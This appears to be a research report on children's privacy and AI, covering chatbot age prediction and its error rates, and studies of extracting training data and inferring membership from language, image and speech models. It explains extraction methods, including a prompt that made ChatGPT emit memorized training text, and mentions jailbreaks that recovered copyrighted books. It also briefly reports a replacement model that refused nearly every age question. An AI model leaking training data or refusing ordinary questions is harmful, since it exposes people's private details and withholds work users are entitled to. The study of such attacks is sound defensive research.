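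Voices also give clues to age, and young children often talk to AI instead of typing. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) used recordings of children under 13 to test language models that accept audio. Between 2.5% and 42.5% of responses put the child above 13, depending on the model and the test. Every model that answered placed some children aged 5 to 11 above 18. Sometimes a model put the same recording under 13 once and over 18 another time. One model gave an age, then contradicted it when asked whether the speaker was above a threshold. Another model's provider replaced it with a successor that refused nearly every question about age, so a company's age check built on the original would have stopped working without any change to the company's own software.

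### The systems that chatbot companies run

OpenAI announced age prediction in September 2025 and began using it on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the usual times of day it is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave as signals. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds the general topics the user talks about. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the safer settings. Since August, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI has moved anyone it estimates to be under 18 into the teenage version, which limits sexual, romantic and violent role play, graphic violence and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave, and it can change later. An adult can reverse it by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an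 outside company.

None of these three pages gives an error rate. The only public figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that OpenAI's system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats the figure and adds that about 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the system would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

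Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 and introduce its own age checks. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology site, Character.AI's system analyses login information, platform activity and third-party signals, with Persona as a fallback. Anthropic does not allow minors to use Claude. Gizmodo reports that in December 2025 the company announced it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. There seem to be no published error rates for either company's system.

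The missing number matters most for adults. Take 1,000 users, of whom 10% are minors, and a system that detects 90% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults. It flags 90 of the 100 minors and 90 of the 900 adults. Half of the people it flags are therefore adults, and it still misses ten minors. In general:

share of flagged users who are minors = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of minors among users, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate among adults.

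| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of flagged users who are minors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | 10% | 52% |
| 90% | 2% | 83% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% |

When minors are a small share of users, reducing false alarms raises the share of flagged users who are actually minors much more than improving detection does. The Journal's 12% corresponds to a detection rate of 88%, but it doesn't measure how many adults the system flags. OpenAI's preference for the safer setting should raise both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, since the system flags more doubtful cases among minors and adults alike. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version, but these don't show how often adults are flagged.

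Whether half is too many depends on what happens to the people flagged. An adult put in ChatGPT's teenage version loses some features and can get them back with a selfie. An adult flagged by Anthropic could lose an account with months of work in it, so Anthropic has more reason to keep false alarms low, even if it then misses more minors.

### Protecting children by profiling them

A system can't give minors extra protection without some way of identifying them, and age prediction does this by analysing the habits of all users, including adults. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI says that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict. It called the checks "a privacy compromise for adults" and "a worthy tradeoff", as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

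Predicting age affects children's privacy too, because the best evidence that a user is twelve is what she says about her school, her parents and her worries. Users who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can verify it with Persona where that option is available, but they have to submit a picture of their face or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate.

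Smaller companies may handle such data less carefully. *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Character.AI's privacy policy allows the company to share data with advertising partners, and warns that new age-check laws could create a valuable store of data for ad targeting. A list of users who are probably fourteen would also be valuable to buyers who might misuse it.

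Companies also can't simply choose not to look for signs of a user's age. Colorado amended its privacy law in 2024 to put extra duties on platforms that know a user is under 18 or wilfully disregard it. Georgetown Law (2025) studied Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI to see what wilful disregard might mean in practice. It found that platforms already hold signs of age, such as the age users declare at sign-up and age-related data in network traffic, which will make it hard for them to claim they didn't know.

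Some designs need less profiling. The detection system for high-risk conversations doesn't estimate an age in every chat, so a question about fractions might never trigger it. Its record of supporting evidence would help a wrongly flagged adult appeal, but it also stores the most revealing things a child said. A company could instead give everyone the teenage settings until they prove they are adults. That would spare children the analysis, but every adult who wanted the full service would have to show their face or a document.

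Age prediction could also keep minors' chats out of training sets, which would address part of the complaint against OpenAI. The company says it limits content and removes advertisements for flagged users, but it does not mention excluding their chats from training, so exclusion still seems to depend on the opt-out.

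## How is training data extracted from a model?

After a company trains a model on a child's chats or a school's website, an outsider can try to recover the words or pictures by prompting the model. This is called an extraction attack. Membership inference only tests whether a particular record was in the training data, but it can also expose a child. For example, if a clinic fine-tuned a chatbot on its teenage patients' messages, proving that a girl's message was in the training data would reveal that she was a patient.

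Researchers have tried both attacks on web pages, office emails, pictures and recorded speech. None of the main studies reports results for minors separately.

### What counts as memorized

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, give a definition that makes memorization measurable. A string s is extractable from a model f with k tokens of context if there is a string p, k tokens long, such that:

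- p followed directly by s appears in the training data of f, and
- f produces s when it starts from p and always picks the most probable next token.

If a model receives the first 50 tokens of the river article and continues with exactly the next 50, it has memorized the passage. A different continuation does not count, even if it is a sensible account of a clean-up. Splitting passages into 50 and 50 tokens is common in the field, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

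The tester needs to have the article already. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore calls this "discoverable" memorization and reserves "extractable" for what an attacker can recover without access to the training set. The school could run this test on its own newspaper, but a stranger who has never seen the article would have to find a prompt that happens to make the model produce it.

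Some text, such as a list of numbers in order, is so predictable that a model can complete it without having seen it. To allow for this, Carlini and Lee's team gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the passages.

The definition can also miss passages that a model produces only some of the time. Chatbots usually choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so an attacker can try again and again. If one attempt reproduces the passage with probability q, the number of attempts n that gives a probability P of at least one success is:

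n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − q)

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to measure how much effort an extraction takes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of extracting the passage within 693 attempts. For a 50-token passage, that 0.1% corresponds to an average probability of about 87% per token, so the model has almost memorized the passage. Yet the standard test would record a failure if the model ranked even one of the 50 correct tokens second.

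### Sampling, ranking and checking

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) targeted GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers chose GPT-2 because the model and the sources of its data were already public.

Researchers used GPT-2 to generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each, some without a prompt and others from a few words of web text. Almost all of the text was new, so they needed a way to pick out the passages that the model might have copied from its training data.

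The obvious way is to pick the passages that GPT-2 considers most probable. That mostly turns up endless repetitions of one phrase, counting from 1 to 100, and software licences that appear on thousands of pages. A better sign is a passage that GPT-2 finds much more probable than it ought to. One of the researchers' measures of this used an ordinary file compression program:

score = compressed size of the passage ÷ ln(perplexity of the passage for GPT-2)

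"I love you. I love you. I love you." compresses to almost nothing, so it gets a low compression score even though GPT-2 predicts it easily. A stranger's name followed by a street address and a phone number hardly compresses at all, so if GPT-2 gives it a high probability, it was probably in the training data. Among passages generated without a prompt, 9 of the 100 candidates picked by probability alone were memorized, compared with 59 of the 100 picked with the compression score.

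Finally, the researchers searched the web for matches to 1,800 candidate sequences, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. They confirmed that 604 came from it. Most were news headlines, error logs, licences and forum posts, but 46 contained names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Some of the sequences each appeared in only one training document.

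A model can also output memorized text without an attack. The same team found at least one copied passage among the 1,000 samples that OpenAI had published to show what GPT-3 could do.

### Model size, repetition and longer prompts

The 604 passages were a tiny part of GPT-2's training set, and the researchers knew they had missed others. The 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues therefore measured memorization directly in models whose training data is public, mainly the GPT-Neo family. These models have 125 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on an 825-gigabyte collection of text called the Pile. The researchers deliberately filled their test sample with passages that appear many times in the Pile, so the study's percentages show how memorization changes but are far above the rates for ordinary text.

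Memorization increased with model size, prompt length, and the number of copies of a passage in the training data. A model ten times larger memorized about 19 percentage points more of the sample. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the passages when the prompt had 50 tokens and 65% when it had 450. The models rarely reproduced a passage that appeared only a few times, but often reproduced one with hundreds of copies.

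On a random sample of the Pile, the 6-billion-weight model correctly completed 7% of 1,000-token passages, while GPT-2 completed 2%. From such comparisons, the researchers estimated that the larger model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, or about 8 gigabytes of text.

A large model can memorize less than a small one from another family. Meta trained its OPT models on a collection that overlapped with the Pile, after removing duplicates. The OPT model with 66 billion weights memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about 500 times smaller. The researchers could not tell whether removing duplicates or some other difference in the data was responsible.

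In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often models generated passages that had appeared a given number of times in their training data. Models generated a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the same pattern held for smaller numbers, doubling the copies would make a passage eight times as likely to appear. If a school's website template printed a notice naming a pupil on every page, that notice would then be at much greater risk than the river article, which appears on one page. Developers can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training. When Kandpal and colleagues tested a model trained on deduplicated data, it emitted about a twentieth as much training text.

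Text that appears only once in the training data can still be extracted. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested a GPT-Neo model on 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in the Pile. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage and 20 attempts, their best method picked out the exact next 50 tokens about half the time. The passages came from a data extraction contest, so the result is weak evidence of the rate for ordinary web pages.

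### Extraction from ChatGPT

By 2023 researchers had found about 600 memorized passages in an attack on GPT-2 and had estimated that other models memorized around 1% of their training data. To find out why these figures were so far apart, Nasr and colleagues repeated the attack on nine models with public training sets, where software could check every output. They counted an output as memorized only if it shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training set. They chose that length because, apart from quotations, new news articles never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with older web text.

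Each model generated a billion tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of a model's output was copied from its training data, including hundreds of thousands to millions of different 50-token passages. The old attack had extracted far more training data than anyone could confirm by searching the web by hand.

Researchers extracted almost no training data with the usual attack from gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT they tested. They then found a type of prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot and write like a model without chat training. With this prompt, it emitted training data 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. Because OpenAI keeps its training set secret, the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. They matched more than 10,000 passages for about $200 in query fees, and estimated that a larger budget would yield at least ten times as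 many.

The researchers told OpenAI in August 2023 and published their findings in November, after the customary 90 days. The prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried. Still, the experiment showed that training a model to be a polite assistant can hide what it has memorized without removing it. A company that tests only its chatbot's normal answers could therefore miss a pupil's address that a different kind of prompt would reveal.

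### Can image models reproduce children's photos?

Human Rights Watch has warned that AI models can reproduce the photos they learn from, including the children's photos it found in LAION-5B. LAION disputed that models trained on the dataset reproduce personal data verbatim. An experiment from the year before Human Rights Watch did its searches helps settle part of this dispute.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) took captions from the training data and had the model generate 500 pictures for each. A model normally produces a different picture each time because it starts from different random noise. If many of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably stored a particular image. The paper then measured the difference between the generated picture and the original, pixel by pixel.

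Researchers prompted Google's Imagen with the 1,000 captions repeated most often in its training data and found 23 memorized images, a rate of 2.3%. They prompted Stable Diffusion, which trained on part of LAION-5B, with the captions of the 350,000 images that had the most copies and found about 100, a rate of 0.03%. The Imagen test, though, covered a much smaller set of only the most repeated captions. The extracted images included photographs of recognisable people.

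LAION's position is therefore wrong as a general statement about models trained on its data, unless "verbatim" means identical in every pixel. But a near-copy would show Maya's face just as clearly as an exact one.

But the experiment does not show that a model would reproduce the photos Human Rights Watch found. The researchers searched among the most duplicated images, and most of the ones they recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 copies in its training set. Many of the family photos had few viewers and did not appear in online searches, so they probably had few copies. Still, when the researchers tested the 500 most unusual images in Imagen's training data, the model reproduced three, each of which had appeared only once. The same test on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion's training data found none.

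An attacker would also need something close to the caption. Someone who can type "Maya, 6, first day at Hillside Primary" already knows her name, age and school, and would gain only her face. A direct test would be to take the captions of the photos that Human Rights Watch reported, enter each one several hundred times, and check whether the model reproduces the photos. Nobody seems to have published such a test. On the evidence so far, a model is unlikely to reproduce a given family photo, but the risk is real for a photo that has spread across many sites.

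### Memory or a good guess?

A model can produce someone's correct email address without having memorized it. Suppose a page about a school orchestra mentions a pupil called Leah Okafor, and all the other addresses on the page follow the pattern firstname.lastname. A model can work out Leah's address from the page even if it never saw that address in training.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish memorization from guessing in 32 languages. They gave three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, the 100 tokens preceding an email address or phone number in the models' public training data. The largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

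They then measured how much of each answer the prompt had already given away:

cue = longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share ÷ length of the answer

If the prompt contains a school's fax number, 555 0142, and the answer is its phone number, 555 0143, the first six of the seven digits match, so the cue is 0.86. The email addresses that the largest model got right had an average cue of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the researchers counted only cases with weak cues, the recovery rate fell to nearly zero in every language. With strong cues, the models could also produce addresses that had never been in their training data.

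In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) got a result that seems to show the opposite. They tested seven older models, all trained on the Pile, which includes emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. They gave the models prompts that contained no text from any real email, then checked the answers against the Enron addresses and phone numbers in the training data. Over three runs, GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model from 2021, produced an average of 374 different real email addresses per 5,000 prompts.

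GPT-J wrote 4,963 different strings that looked like email addresses, but only 7.5% were genuine. A smaller model given another set of prompts wrote 1,632 such strings, of which 27 were genuine. A study that counts every string that looks like personal data can therefore greatly overstate a leak.

The researchers acknowledge that a model may have produced some genuine addresses by following the company's naming pattern. But the number of times an address appeared in the training data made a large difference:

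| Times the address appears in the training data | Addresses | Recovered in at least one run | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

These models did much better on addresses they had seen often, so much of the leak is probably memory rather than guessing from a naming pattern. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile, because models do memorize contact details, but mostly those that recur dozens of times, and a typical address on a web page does not. Enron's staff were adults, and their addresses recurred because email signatures and quoted replies repeated them. Most children's details have no such reason to recur, although a pupil whose name and school address appear on every page of a club's website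 would be an exception.

The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) prompted seven small open models with the 200 tokens that came before contact details on English web pages, and then with translations of the same text. The 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 produced 329 of 4,695 email addresses from the English text and 195 from the French. When the researchers paraphrased the English, the models produced between a quarter and a third of the original number of email addresses and Twitter handles. A paraphrase in another language cut it to about a tenth. Rewording can also remove cues, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorized the rest. In practice, someone who has the page that mentions Leah is a greater threat than someone who only knows roughly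 what it was about, even if the page is no longer online.

For Leah, a correct guess is as bad as a memorized address, because a stranger learns where she lives either way. Removing her record from the training set would stop a model from memorizing it, but the model could still guess an address that follows an obvious pattern.

### Was a particular record in the training set?

Membership inference usually starts from the loss, which tends to be lower on text that a model has trained on. A simple test flags a record as part of the training set if its loss falls below a threshold. This test can be wrong because some text is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it.

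Stronger attacks use reference models to correct for this. The attacker trains many models, some with the record and some without it, and measures each model's loss on the record. If the target model's loss is similar to that of the models trained on the record, the attacker concludes that the target was trained on it too.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest attacks of this type on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. They trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The attack could succeed, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen member as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An outsider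 would have to train many reference models for each target, which would be extremely expensive for a commercial chatbot.

An AUC can hide how little a positive result means for one child. Suppose a regulator has the chats of 100,000 minors from a company's logs and wants to know which ones the company trained on. The training set included 1% of them. The regulator's test detects 5% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

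The test flags 50 of the 1,000 chats that were in the set and 99 of the 99,000 that were not. The chance that a flagged chat was in the set is therefore 50 ÷ 149, or about 34%. The test misses the other 950 chats that were in the set.

The formula given earlier for age checks covers other cases too, with the share of records that were in the set in place of the share of minors:

| Share of records in the set | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance that a flagged record was in the set | Chance that an unflagged record was in the set |
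|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 34% | 0.95% |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 4.8% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.095% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 49% |

The last column shows that a negative result barely changes the probability when the detection rate is so low. If a mother's estimate of the chance that her daughter's chat was in the training set was 1%, a negative result would lower it only to 0.95%. Evidence from outside the model can matter more than the test. If a page is in a Common Crawl snapshot that the developer is known to have used, the chance that it was in the training set may be 50% or higher before anyone runs a test.

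Kandpal and colleagues measured detection at the same false alarm rate of 0.1%, using model-generated passages. Their best method detected 60% of the copied passages that had many duplicates in the training set, but only 10% of those that appeared there once. They chose this false alarm rate because about one passage in 1,000 was a copy. With copies that rare, a flagged passage would be a real copy 38% of the time if it had many duplicates and 9% of the time if it appeared once.

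A high AUC can come from differences between datasets rather than from memorization. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested two open models that accept sound. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, the attack on one model reached an AUC of 0.94, but a simple classifier that used only features of the sound, and never the model, reached 0.998. The recordings in the training set differed from those in the comparison set, perhaps in how people had processed them, and the attack had detected that difference. On datasets without such a difference, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.52.

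A weak signal remained in some tests but disappeared when the researchers replaced the speaker with a synthetic voice reading the same words. They infer that these models memorise a particular person saying a particular thing, rather than the voice or the words alone. This is uncertain because the clearest example came from a dataset in which the sound features alone gave an AUC of 0.67. If they are right, a reading app could reduce the risk by replacing pupils' voices with synthetic ones, but a recogniser trained on the result would learn little about how children sound. The datasets were not collections of children's speech, so the test would have to be repeated on recordings of children.

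### A low score on one test doesn't rule out the other

Membership inference means determining whether a record was in a model's training set. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) shows that a low risk of membership inference does not guarantee a low risk of extraction, or the reverse, so membership inference is not a general measure of privacy.

Membership inference depends on how much training changed the probability of a text, while extraction depends on how high the probability is afterwards. A model may recite a famous nursery rhyme on request, yet a test may be unable to tell whether one copy was in its training set, because the rhyme would be easy to predict without that copy. Conversely, if training raises the probability of a girl's message from one in a trillion to one in a million, a test could in principle detect the change, but an attacker would still need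 about a million attempts on average to make the model write the message.

Liu and colleagues propose directly measuring the effort needed to extract training data. Under their definition, a model is (l, b)-inextractable if any attacker who can only send prompts needs at least 2^b attempts, on average, to obtain any protected run of l tokens. For b = 20, that is about a million attempts. Differential privacy, a training method, limits how much any one record can change a model, but it does not by itself keep the model from reproducing text that was already probable.

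Membership tests don't help much with extraction either. Al Sahili and colleagues used a range of them to choose among a model's 20 attempts at continuing a passage. A few did slightly better than choosing the most probable attempt, most did about the same, and some did worse.

### What is known about current commercial models

Most of these measurements come from models that are small or several years old, because researchers can check the output only if they know the training data. The companies behind the leading chatbots keep their training data secret and limit what outsiders can see. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's interface for GPT-5 returned no token probabilities and did not let users control how the model chose its tokens. Claude's returned no probabilities either, while Gemini's returned the 20 most probable tokens at each step. The ranking method that worked on GPT-2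 needs those probabilities, so attackers on the more closed systems have to compare the output with text they find elsewhere.

Deployed models still contain memorized text. Luo, Yu and colleagues cite work by Ahmed and colleagues, who recovered large parts of copyrighted books from such models almost word for word, in some cases by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The safeguards on deployed models therefore do not reliably block long copied passages. The same models may not reproduce a school newspaper article, though, because a bestseller has many more copies and quotations online. No public study seems to have counted how often the newest models reproduce personal details.

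Text extracted from chats is the hardest for an outsider to verify. Nasr and colleagues could confirm that ChatGPT was repeating training data because the same passages were on the public web. If a chatbot repeated the message in which the girl with the fractions homework mentioned her parents' separation, a researcher would have no public copy to compare it with and would probably assume the chatbot had invented it. Only the girl, someone who knew her well or the company with the original log could recognise it.

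## Are children's records more exposed than adults'?

No published study seems to have compared extraction or standard membership inference for minors and adults, whether in text, faces, speech or medical records. The closest comparison is in an appendix to *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), which breaks down the results of an unusual attack by age group. Children under 10 were much more exposed than other patients in one dataset, but young people were hardly exposed in another. Any broader answer has to draw on research into rare records in general.

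### The one comparison by age

Some systems explain a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. An attacker can submit someone's record and check whether the system shows that same record. If it does, the record was certainly in the training set.

The researchers tried this on simple models, each trained on 2,000 records. Some predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Others used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table shows how often a training record appeared in the explanation of its own prediction.

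| Group | Share of the data | If the system displays 1 record | 5 records | 10 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, all patients | 100% | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Hospital, aged 0–10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital, aged 10–20 | 0.7% | 23% | 62% | 95% |
| Census, everyone | 100% | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Census, aged 10–20 | 5% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The figures for the youngest patients are based on about four children in each of ten runs, and the 10–20 group mixes minors with young adults. Standard membership inference on the same two datasets did no better than guessing, so the children's exposure came from the explanations.

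In the census data, only 3 of the 2,510 people under 20 earned more than $50,000, and none of the three was in a training set. The model could therefore learn that young people have low incomes without relying on any one person's record. Being young reduced exposure in this dataset but increased it in the other, where young people did not follow such an easy rule.

### Why models memorize rare records

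Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may have to memorize rare examples to be accurate. His argument concerns models that attach labels, such as software that names the animal in a photo:

1. A label such as "bird" covers many smaller groups, such as herons in flight. A few groups are common and a great many are rare, which gives the data a "long tail".
2. In a training set of n photos, many groups therefore appear only once. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 groups and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind.
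3. The other photos give little help with a lone example, so the model can get it right only by storing its label.
4. Storing the label pays off if the group makes up roughly 1/n of all photos, because more herons in flight will turn up later. It is useless if nothing like the photo ever appears again.
5. One photo isn't enough to tell these two cases apart, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize both.

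In the numerical example, refusing to memorize adds about 7 percentage points of error, when even the best possible method is wrong about 15% of the time. Feldman measures memorization by comparing models trained with and without the example:

memorization = P(right label, trained with it) − P(right label, trained without it)

If the model names the heron correctly 95% of the time when trained with the photo and 20% when trained without it, the result is 0.75, which is high. Feldman and Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) and found that memorized images significantly improved accuracy on similar new images. However, it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets, according to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). A label is also much less to store than a whole text. *Memorization in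 deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension to language models that replaces the label with a measure such as how accurately the model predicts each next token.

If the theory holds for speech, leaving most children out of the training data may increase the risk for the few who remain. A recogniser trained on thousands of adults and one five-year-old would improve a lot by fitting her recording closely, but a close fit makes her easier to detect. Adding recordings of more five-year-olds would also improve the recogniser, and would probably make hers less conspicuous.

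### Removing the most exposed records

A developer might try to solve the problem by deleting the riskiest records and training again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, using a standard set of 50,000 small labelled pictures. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the set to measure how easily membership inference detected each picture, then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures and repeated the experiment.

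Before any pictures were removed, the attack detected 1.5% of the training set at a false alarm rate of 0.01%. It detected only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed pictures, so removing the other 5,000 should have cut the risk 15-fold. After the model was retrained on the 45,000 alone, the attack detected 0.6% of them. Pictures that had been fairly ordinary were now the outliers. Removing 5,000 random pictures instead made almost no difference, so the smaller dataset was not the cause.

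Nobody seems to have tested this on children's data. If the effect carries over, a speech company that drops its recordings of five-year-olds could make the seven-year-olds the most unusual speakers left in the data. The researchers also warn that removing one person's data on request may make someone else easier to detect.

### Uneven risk between groups

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the privacy risk to individual patients in seven medical datasets. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. On average across patients, the privacy attack was little better than guessing, but for a few patients it was almost always right. In a dataset of skin photographs, the share of patients for whom it was almost always right rose from zero to one in ten as model size increased.

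They then examined the most exposed 1% of records. In emergency department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared in this group more than twice as often as in the dataset overall. Among mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in this group as overall, although the models were trained to judge breast density, without information about tumours. Small groups tended to be over-represented, but group size explained only part of the differences. The comparison covered race, sex, insurance, diagnosis and imaging protocol, but not age.

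Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested whether patients are more exposed when a chest X-ray model can easily read their age, sex or race from the image. In one dataset this made almost no difference. In the other, under the heaviest training, patients whose age was easier to read were slightly less exposed. Patients with many findings, rare findings or X-rays unlike the others were more exposed, though these features left most of the variation unexplained. The youngest age group was "under 40", so the study cannot separate children from young adults. Still, it suggests that a child's record would be at risk because it is unusual, not because the model can tell that it belongs to a child.

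Exposure also depends on the developer's choices. With one of the image encoders, training for 30 passes through the data instead of 5 raised the attack's AUC from 0.694 to 0.907 without improving diagnosis. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, also found that methods for making a model fairer between groups do not always increase exposure. A company may therefore be able to improve a recogniser for children without putting them at greater risk.

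For synthetic speech, *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) found that male speakers were more exposed than female speakers, possibly because women's voices vary more and are harder to tell apart. Recordings with more high-frequency sound were also more exposed. Children's voices are high and variable, so their pitch might make them more exposed while their variability makes them less so.

### How unusual is a child's record?

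Suppose a nine-year-old writes "we pickt up all the liter". A model trained mostly on edited text gives "pickt" a tiny probability. Training on the sentence could raise that probability many times, but "picked" would probably remain more likely. The misspelling could therefore make it easier to detect that the sentence was in the training data, but harder to extract the sentence from the model. Mistakes that many children make are less distinctive. Homework answers are also less distinctive, because thousands of pupils answer the same questions.

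Luo, Yu and colleagues cite evidence that, among similar languages, multilingual models tend to memorize more from those with less training data. Models may also memorize more from children's writing if it is scarce in their training data, but that is a guess.

A small school's website may be unlike anything else in the corpus, which would make its pages easier to detect. But a filter may exclude those pages before training, in which case the model can't leak them. The GPT-3-style filter gave articles from small rural schools lower scores.

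Rare names pose a clearer risk than common ones. If only one page mentions Leah Okafor, a model has no other examples of what follows her name. An Emma Smith shares her name with thousands of people, so a leaked detail might belong to any of them.

That doubt is central to *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), which argues that people can usually deny the result of a membership test. An attacker who knows a boy's age, sex and postcode and finds a matching record may have found another boy. The attacker can be certain only if the training data covers the whole population, in which case the test is unnecessary. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) sets similarly strict conditions for a real threat, but makes an exception for sensitive datasets, such as those from addiction treatment programmes.

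The argument applies better to rows in a table than to messages. Probably nobody else has typed the same words as the girl who wrote about her parents' separation, but an attacker who already has her exact message learns only that a company trained on it.

### One school page and a national news story

The best reason to expect children's records to be less exposed is that most pages naming a child have few copies. The river article, which names a classmate, is on one page, while 300 sites carried the national news story about a boy rescued from a flood.

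If a model revealed children's details as often as models revealed email addresses in the Enron tests by Makhlouf and colleagues, it would reveal details of about 2 in every 1,000 children in the classmate's position and about 270 in every 1,000 in the boy's position.

Deduplication would only partly protect the boy. It might reduce 300 copies to 40 rewritten versions, but each would still give his name, age and village. The model could learn these facts without memorizing any one passage, and a test that looks for 50 matching tokens would miss them.

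Wei and colleagues describe a measure of memorization that counts how many training examples contain an extractable piece of text. They suggest that text found in many examples may be common knowledge, like a city's postcode, while text found in very few is more worrying. The boy's case doesn't fit that rule, because newspapers repeated his name widely and at eighteen he may not want strangers to know about the flood.

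A web-scale model probably poses little risk of exposing a typical child's details from a school page, and there is no good evidence that the risk is higher than for an adult on a similar page. Fine-tuning is more worrying because a reading app or clinic may train a model on a small dataset many times over, and a child with an unusual voice or illness may be the only such case in it.

### Harms that need no memorization

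A model can expose a child whose data was never in its training set. Given a girl's public posts, it may infer her school, home area or age from details that reveal little separately, such as a sports day, a blazer and a delayed bus. This is called attribute inference. If each clue fitted one school in ten and the clues were independent, only one school in a thousand would fit all three. Removing the posts from the training set would not prevent this, because they are in the prompt.

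*A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) notes that software can predict a speaker's language and even health from speech, as well as age. A wrong guess about a child's health could also do harm.

Children may be easier to locate than adults because they are at school at known hours and because relatives and clubs post about them. But adults have usually left many more years of posts. No study seems to have measured which matters more.

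Image tools can also produce a realistic likeness of a particular child from a few public photos. The Brazilian girls whose classmates made fake images of them were at risk because their photos were available, whether or not any model had trained on those photos.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could plant invented records, called canaries, in a training set and count how many leak. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this technique and reports that leakage rises with the canaries' exposure in training.

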